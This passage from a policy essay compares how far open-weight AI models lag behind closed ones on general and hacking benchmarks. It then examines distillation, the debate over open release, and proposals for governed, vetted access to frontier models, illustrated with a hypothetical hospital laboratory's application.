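Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each open model's weights came out to the first public closed model with the same score on a general index. The research group Epoch AI calculated an average lag on a similar index. AISI compared models on hacking tasks, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

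| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
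| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025. The longer lag on private questions may mean that some open models do well on public tests because they were trained on similar questions.

A short lag in general ability can also hide a longer one in a particular skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found it far behind the latest frontier models at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

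Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use. Open models probably lag further behind models that only vetted users can get, such as Mythos Preview when it came out in April. The lag behind these restricted models matters more for judging trusted access.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before it published the weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the exercises it used to improve the model, but kept general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these cuts, so the cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

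The reduction is small next to the improvement since K3, probably because anyone who is good at writing and repairing software already knows much of what an attacker needs. The cuts may still have mattered, because they lowered K3.1 Pro's score on these attacks from above that of DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7% by Moonshot's count) to below it.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is weaker than it sounds because the best hacking models are closed and their owners vet users. An open model could stay well behind that frontier and still give attackers capabilities they could not get before. A better test would compare a new open model with the models anyone can already download.

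### Distillation

Hosted access can help competitors build substitutes. In July, The Decoder reported that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder thought K3's weak hacking results fitted the accusation. This may be because Fable 5 passed many risky security questions to an older model, so its answers would have taught a competitor little about attacks. But the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released K3, because the US government's directive took it offline for most of June. That left little time for large-scale copying, but does not rule it out.

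In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

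If distillation is the main reason competitors catch up, a company could lengthen their lag considerably by catching the accounts that collect its model's answers in bulk. If it is one cause of several, competitors will catch up nearly as fast. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's progress to much more computing power in the later stages of training. Both explanations could be partly true, since a developer can use both distilled answers and its own computing power.

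### A head start of five months

Suppose a company offers vetted defenders a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and an equivalent open model arrives eight months later. If vetting takes three months, an organisation that applies on the first day has a five-month advantage over attackers who have to wait for the open model. The advantage depends heavily on both numbers:

| Open equivalent arrives after | Advantage if vetting takes three months | Advantage if vetting takes two weeks |
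|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5 months | About 7½ months |
| 6 months | 3 months | About 5½ months |
| 4 months | 1 month | About 3½ months |
| 64 days | None: the open model arrives about four weeks before approval | 50 days |

Slow vetting can therefore use up most of the time the scheme is meant to provide. An organisation that hears about the scheme late has even less time. If it applies four months after the launch and waits three months to be vetted, it has one month left even in the eight-month case.

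Defenders also need time for repairs, so a head start helps them little if their software supplier is slow. If an organisation takes two months to make and install all the fixes, three of the five months remain for finding flaws. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

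Once an open equivalent arrives, vetting users of the old closed model does much less good, because attackers can use the open one and the people who still apply are mostly honest. The company should promise in advance to loosen the rules for the old model at that point and have its reviewers work on the next one.

### The argument over open release

Supporters of open release argue it exposes models to more scrutiny. Konwinski thinks safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that this takes many people who are free to challenge each other's assumptions. AISI agrees that some safety research requires access to model weights, and one of its teams does such research. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

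Open models also protect users against a sudden withdrawal. A hospital running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected during the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses that a large company might never have served, such as speech models for the Māori language and a program that diagnoses cassava diseases offline on a farmer's phone.

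Konwinski's broadest concern is that a few companies could hold too much power. If researchers can reach the frontier only by joining one of them, those companies decide which questions anyone can study. He takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but thinks concentrating control is also dangerous, even when the people in charge mean well.

These are good reasons to publish most models, but weaker reasons to publish one that gives people a new ability to cause mass harm. Outside researchers may find a serious problem in a published model, but its developer can fix it only in future versions. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Researchers could do much of the same scrutiny in an enclave while the developer kept control of the weights. An organisation that needs a dependable backup can often use an open model that is a few months old.

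Open release also spreads power less than its supporters hope. Tan and colleagues note that well-funded private companies trained all of the strongest and most widely used open models. In May 2025, one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads, while a comparable model from the non-profit OLMo project had 29,000. Tan and colleagues point out that a company like Meta can stop publishing models whenever it likes. Konwinski accepts that openness "at all costs" is not the answer. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic money, enough computing power and access to the best models.

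Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models may carry a higher risk but that all powerful models should face safety tests, according to Semafor. Testing them all is fair, because closed models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But the test for publishing a model's weights should be stricter, because the developer cannot reverse that decision. Toh and Jain would allow open weights for less capable models and keep the most capable ones on hosted services.

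### Why hosted access is easier to govern

Some of these differences help an AI company if it keeps the model's weights. A company that hosts its model can close an account within seconds, whereas CIMMYT cannot take back wheat seed it has posted.

The company can also check requests against the user's stated purpose, and ask why an account opened to summarise medical notes is being used to search for flaws in a bank's software. It might do this only for the riskiest kinds of request, because hospitals have good reasons to object to a company reading everything they send.

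AI models are replaced quickly, which limits the damage from a bad rule. Seed users have had the same contract since 2006, but an AI company can correct its terms with each new model. An applicant wrongly refused today may be able to download an equivalent model within a year. That helps a researcher more than a hospital under cyberattack, which needs access immediately.

AI agents work much faster than people, but a host can record each request they make, limit how many run at the same time and stop them all at once. No biosafety inspector has that kind of control over a laboratory. The host still has to notice a problem in time to stop the agents, so it should set limits before it grants access rather than rely on someone to read the records.

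Private ownership is harder to overcome, because AI companies have less reason than influenza manufacturers to accept binding duties. Governments may have to impose those duties by law.

Hosted access also depends on keeping the weights secure. If someone stole them and posted them online, the company could no longer cut off access to the model by closing accounts.

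## Proposals for a shared access body for frontier AI

A company that hosts its own model decides who can use it, monitors their use and hears their complaints. Several proposals would give some of these jobs to a body that does not sell the model. Some proposals mainly set rules, while others would pay for computers. Governments have gone furthest in setting up one that shares safety tests instead of models.

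### Three tiers, and the strictest one wins

Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 consists of small models for learning, which anyone may use anonymously or whose weights anyone may download. Tier 2 is for research and business, and requires identity checks and usage logging that get stricter as models become more capable. Tier 3 is for models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use, through a service that logs what they do.

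An assessor rates each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is built for, and its intended use and safety record combined. The highest of the four ratings sets the system's tier. A small model that designs proteins might rate Tier 1 for capability and autonomy and Tier 2 for intended use. But Toh and Jain treat biological design as a high-consequence field, so the model could rate Tier 3 for its field, which would put it in Tier 3 overall. Averaging the four ratings would have put it in Tier 2.

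The rule stops a developer from offsetting one dangerous property with three harmless ones. But it also means that a single overly strict rating can put a system in too high a tier. If each of the four ratings had an independent 10% chance of being too strict, about 34% of the systems that belong in Tier 1 would end up in a higher tier. Developers and users would need a way to challenge a rating, and the proposal doesn't include one.

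Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The comparison is a little optimistic. Companies follow internet standards so that their products can connect with everyone else's, but a model works just as well if its developer ignores an access standard.

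### Access policies for developers

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) proposed a research field called model access governance. It would study which groups should get access to which parts of a model, and what they should be allowed to do with them. For example, a government institute might examine the weights, while approved researchers retrain the model through an interface and the public only chats with it. Evaluators should test each kind of access separately, because a model that is safe to chat with may become dangerous once somebody can retrain it.

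They also set a timetable. Within six months, evaluators would start testing different kinds of access. Within a year, companies would publish their criteria for widening or withdrawing access. Governments would later consider regulation and ways to help people who lose access. International bodies would work towards shared commitments over about three years.

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed a "responsible access policy" for AI companies. A developer would test what its model can do under each kind of access, assess what different groups could do with it, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define a trusted party.

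OpenAI and Anthropic have since done part of this by publishing requirements for applicants to their cybersecurity programmes. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, so users get little of the certainty that an advance commitment is meant to provide. Kembery and Reed acknowledge that looser access may bring a company more paying customers even if it helps malicious users. A policy that the company writes and applies itself, and can change, is weak protection against that incentive.

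### A publicly funded research commons

The research commons that Konwinski wants would have its own staff, and companies would help governments and philanthropists pay for it. He does not expect its budget to match those of the largest AI companies. He thinks having less money might push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook.

*There is a Model for That* (Koth, 2025) describes the nearest precedent, the language model BLOOM. More than 1,000 researchers from over 250 institutions built it, and French public research organisations paid for the training. On standard tests it was about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier. A public project can therefore produce a model that scientists are free to study, but a hospital under cyberattack may need a model closer to the current frontier. To offer one, the commons would have to persuade companies to contribute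 their models.

Konwinski objects to a "permissioned frontier" but does not explain how the commons would vet its users. If the commons hosted a company's strongest model, it would have to require permission too.

### CERN for AI

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for institutions with quite different purposes. The most ambitious is a publicly funded research facility that a group of countries would govern together. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets three conditions for it. The facility would have to build researchers' ability to test for safety before giving them computing power or models, let outsiders audit its physical and digital security, and let countries in the global South share in owning and governing it.

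The first condition is sensible, but the countries with the fewest trained evaluators would wait longest unless the facility also paid for their training. The institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, expected the February 2026 summit in New Delhi to produce a concrete plan for the facility. The summit's declaration does not mention it.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments could discuss a smaller project at the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. This would be a CERN-like institution that audits AI models for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to. Auditing would cost far less than building a frontier model. The institution would also avoid competing with private companies that already have better models, a problem CERN never faced because no company owned a better particle accelerator.

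Other proposals would spread the work across several institutions. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, favours a network of national institutes that use common standards, with no central authority. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes regional hubs with shared computing power, supported by a voluntary trust fund or credits. Voluntary funding risks relying on a few donors. Two countries gave about two-thirds of what governments donated to the seed treaty's fund.

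A United Nations University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), argued that nobody could "copy-paste" an existing institution to govern frontier AI. It advised the UN to build agreement on norms and leave technical regulation to others, partly because the UN had little technical expertise.

### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit produced two projects, the Trusted AI Commons and the Global AI Impact Commons, neither of which shares frontier models. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons and "take note of" the Global AI Impact Commons. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which describes the projects as voluntary.

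The Trusted AI Commons is a collection of tools for testing and auditing AI systems. *India AI Summit*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, reports that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons' framework, but the United States did not. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. Members have no binding obligations. The tools could still help a government, such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's, test an AI system for fairness before buying it.

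The Global AI Impact Commons collects examples of AI projects that have worked, so that other countries can copy them. Singh and colleagues, whose institute contributed to it, want it to also include failures, and warn that it will become unreliable without permanent staff and funding. Separately, 13 AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages, but neither promise gives a country access to a model.

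Follow-up has been modest. India and its partners asked developers to submit open-source testing tools for the Trusted AI Commons by the end of March. According to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), the summit created no means of enforcement. In July, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the summits still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and the agenda each host chose.

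A smaller group made the next substantial promises on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of room to decline. The United States, China and India did not sign, and the declaration does not promise anyone the use of a model.

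Most of these proposals resemble something that an existing steward already does, but each lacks a rule it would need to govern access to a frontier model:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Borrowed rule | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-tier model | Undecided | Stricter checks for more dangerous pathogens | Appeal against a rating |
| Responsible access policies | Developers | Published terms, as for seeds | Enforcement from outside the company |
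| Research commons | Governments, donors and companies | Shared facilities, as in astronomy | Right to refuse a dangerous user |
| CERN for AI | Member governments | Joint ownership, as at CERN | Duty on developers to supply models |
| Trusted AI Commons | Undecided, though India hosts the secretariat | Open collections, as at CGIAR | Any access to models |

### A hospital laboratory applies

The following case illustrates how the borrowed rules might work together. Suppose a group of governments has set up an access body, and several developers have agreed to host models for the people it approves. A public hospital laboratory in Zambia wants to learn which mutations make tuberculosis resistant to drugs. It asks to use a restricted biology model that predicts the effects of mutations.

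The laboratory first needs a sponsor, as it would under the US rules for dangerous pathogens. An official at the national public health institute confirms in a signed letter that the laboratory's three scientists work there and that the project is real. The official might sign without checking, or somebody might forge the letter, as Larry Wayne Harris did to get plague bacteria, so the access body calls the institute on a number it has found itself. If the institute will not deal with the hospital, a regional university network can act as sponsor.

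The hospital and the developer then accept a standard contract that neither can alter, like the one for seeds. The scientists may use the model only for this project, and the developer may not train on their data. OpenAI's biology contract makes most customers cover certain costs if their misuse harms others. A public hospital may be unable to promise that, so this step could fail. The standard contract could exempt public bodies, with an insurance fund to cover the risk.

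Next the body checks the model's risk tier. Under Toh and Jain's rule, the model belongs in Tier 3 because of its field, even if it is weak at everything else. The precedent for tiers is the US pathogen rules, but officials there have added agents to the strictest category and never removed one. To avoid the same problem, the body reviews each model's tier every six months. It also offers a limited version of the model that answers questions only about known tuberculosis drugs.

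The reviewers have ten working days to decide. Webb's applicants know in advance when they will get an answer, whereas one facility waited about five years for approval under the American pathogen programme. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the laboratory gets the limited version on the eleventh day, and a senior official has five more days to decide on the full one. Granting the full version automatically would be reckless for this model, but automatic refusal would let the body reject applicants by doing nothing.

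Once approved, the scientists use the model on the developer's computers, much as researchers work on UK Biobank's platform. They could lose access if the developer's government intervened. ENISA lost access this way when the United States suspended foreign access to Mythos 5. The contract cannot prevent this, so the body can only arrange a substitute, such as an older model on computers in another country.

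The host logs every request, whereas the records that pathogen laboratories keep for inspectors depend on staff writing things down. The logs could identify patients or reveal unpublished ideas, so the scientists remove patients' names before entering any data, and the access body keeps the logs away from the developer's product teams. The logs might also go unread, so software flags requests that have nothing to do with tuberculosis.

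The laboratory must publish its results within a year. The seed contract imposes a similar duty to share non-confidential results, and the one-year limit comes from the Webb telescope. The laboratory must report any finding that affects treatment to health authorities immediately. A reviewer reads each paper before publication because some findings might help someone make the bacterium harder to treat. The dispute over the H5N1 papers showed that such a reviewer needs a system for sharing sensitive details with selected scientists, and that the system must be in place before there are any details to share.

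In the fourth month, the software flags a scientist for asking about a different, more dangerous microbe. The body suspends her account but leaves her two colleagues' accounts open. If it could not tell which account was responsible, it might have to shut out the whole laboratory. Inspectors of pathogen laboratories can similarly suspend a registration while an institution corrects a problem.

She appeals to a single reviewer, who works for neither the developer nor its government and has five working days to decide. The seed contract provides for independent arbitration, but a full arbitration would take too long here. A patient's sample had unexpectedly contained the microbe, as also happens in ordinary hospital laboratories, so the reviewer restores her access and adds the microbe to the approved project. The appeal would be much harder if the suspension were based on secret intelligence,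 because few governments would show it to a foreign reviewer.

### Cost, leaks and delay

Vetting need not be very expensive, although developers may object that the proposal involves a lot of administration for one laboratory. If the body received 5,000 applications a year and each took two days of staff time, it would need about 40 reviewers. At $150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $6 million a year, about a fifth of what influenza manufacturers pay WHO annually. Computing time could cost much more, and public hospitals in poor countries could not pay commercial prices for it.

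Security officials are more likely to worry about leaks. The body would not need the model's weights, but its reviewers would see logs and some evidence of what the model can do. A hostile government might try to place someone among the reviewers. The body could limit each reviewer to the files for one case and leave the most sensitive test results with the national institute that produced them. Some answers may be too dangerous to give any user, however well vetted, so the developer should be able to withhold them on grounds set out in the contract.

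Slow negotiations need not stop access, although both groups can cite the seed treaty's 12 years of talks as evidence that an international body would be too slow. Gene banks kept sending out seeds throughout those talks. An access body's staff could likewise keep deciding individual cases while its members revised the technical criteria by majority vote.

Capture is harder to prevent. Developers would know more about their models than the body's staff did, and might hire away its best people. If developers also funded the body, it could become reluctant to rule against them. A fixed formula for contributions would help, since no company could then threaten to cut its payment after a decision it disliked. The body should also publish its refusal rates by country and have independent experts review them, much as 18 experts monitor the influenza framework. Governments could also capture the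 body, particularly the one in whose country most of the models run.

### What excluded countries may object to

Governments without a frontier developer could reasonably ask why their hospitals should undergo so many checks for a service that another country can switch off. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) see a wider pattern in which countries in the global South offer their land, resources and populations to help AI companies expand. An access body might add to this pattern if it let companies look generous while keeping control.

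Seats on the governing body and a real appeals process would answer part of this, but they would not make a country independent. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Voice and Access in AI* lists limited computing infrastructure, mostly English data and an uneven spread of skilled people among the barriers these countries face, and an account on somebody else's model removes none of them. Similarly, an Indian minister told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that countries in the global South must close their capacity gaps before they can take part meaningfully in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

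A country can use the access body and build its own capacity at the same time. A laboratory that needs a restricted model this year cannot wait for a national one. But the body should not require exclusive use of its services, and it should let countries run open models as a backup. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments help people who lose access, which would also be worth including. Governments could, for example, pay a hospital's costs of switching to another model.

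### Why a developer would join

A developer that joins gives up some control over its customers and lets outsiders examine its decisions, while competitors that stay out do neither. Influenza manufacturers accepted WHO's contract because they needed the viruses, so an access body would also need something that developers want or cannot avoid.

The most direct option is for a government to require developers by law to accept the body's decisions before selling a restricted model in its territory. The United States could do the most, because its companies make the strongest models, but Singh and colleagues report that the US government strongly opposed any mechanism for global AI governance at the New Delhi summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that its endorsement of the declaration may mean it would accept voluntary cooperation. Brookings' *A summer of AI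 summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build alternative institutions.

A first version might therefore have to start without either country. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere signed the Paris declaration, as did their governments. Their models are not the strongest, so a trial with them would provide little evidence of how the body would handle the most dangerous capabilities. It would at least test whether reviewers could meet their deadlines and hospitals could complete the forms.

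Governments also buy a lot of software, so they could agree to buy AI for hospitals and schools only from developers that had joined the access body. The Future of Life Institute recommends that emerging economies use their combined market power to demand safety documents and compliance from foreign AI companies, citing India's 900 million consumers.

Limiting liability might persuade developers that worry about lawsuits to take part. In the Paris declaration, governments recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A law could limit what a developer owes for misuse by a user the body had approved. Suppose a developer faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $5 billion. Its expected cost is $5 million a year, so halving the payment would save it an expected $2.5 million a year. That is a small inducement for a company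 with billions in revenue, though insurers might value it more. The developer should lose the protection if it ignores warnings in its own logs, because otherwise it would have less reason to read them.

Public computing may be the most practical incentive to join, because developers need electricity, land and chips now. India's 2026 budget introduced a long-term tax holiday for cloud companies that use data centres in the country, and an Indian company announced plans with OpenAI for a one-gigawatt data centre. A government could offer such a tax break only to developers that joined the access body and reserved 1% of the site's capacity for the body's users, which would be ten megawatts at a one-gigawatt site. Zambia may not attract a data centre of that size, so its hospitals would depend on the host country agreeing to share the reserved capacity with its neighbours.
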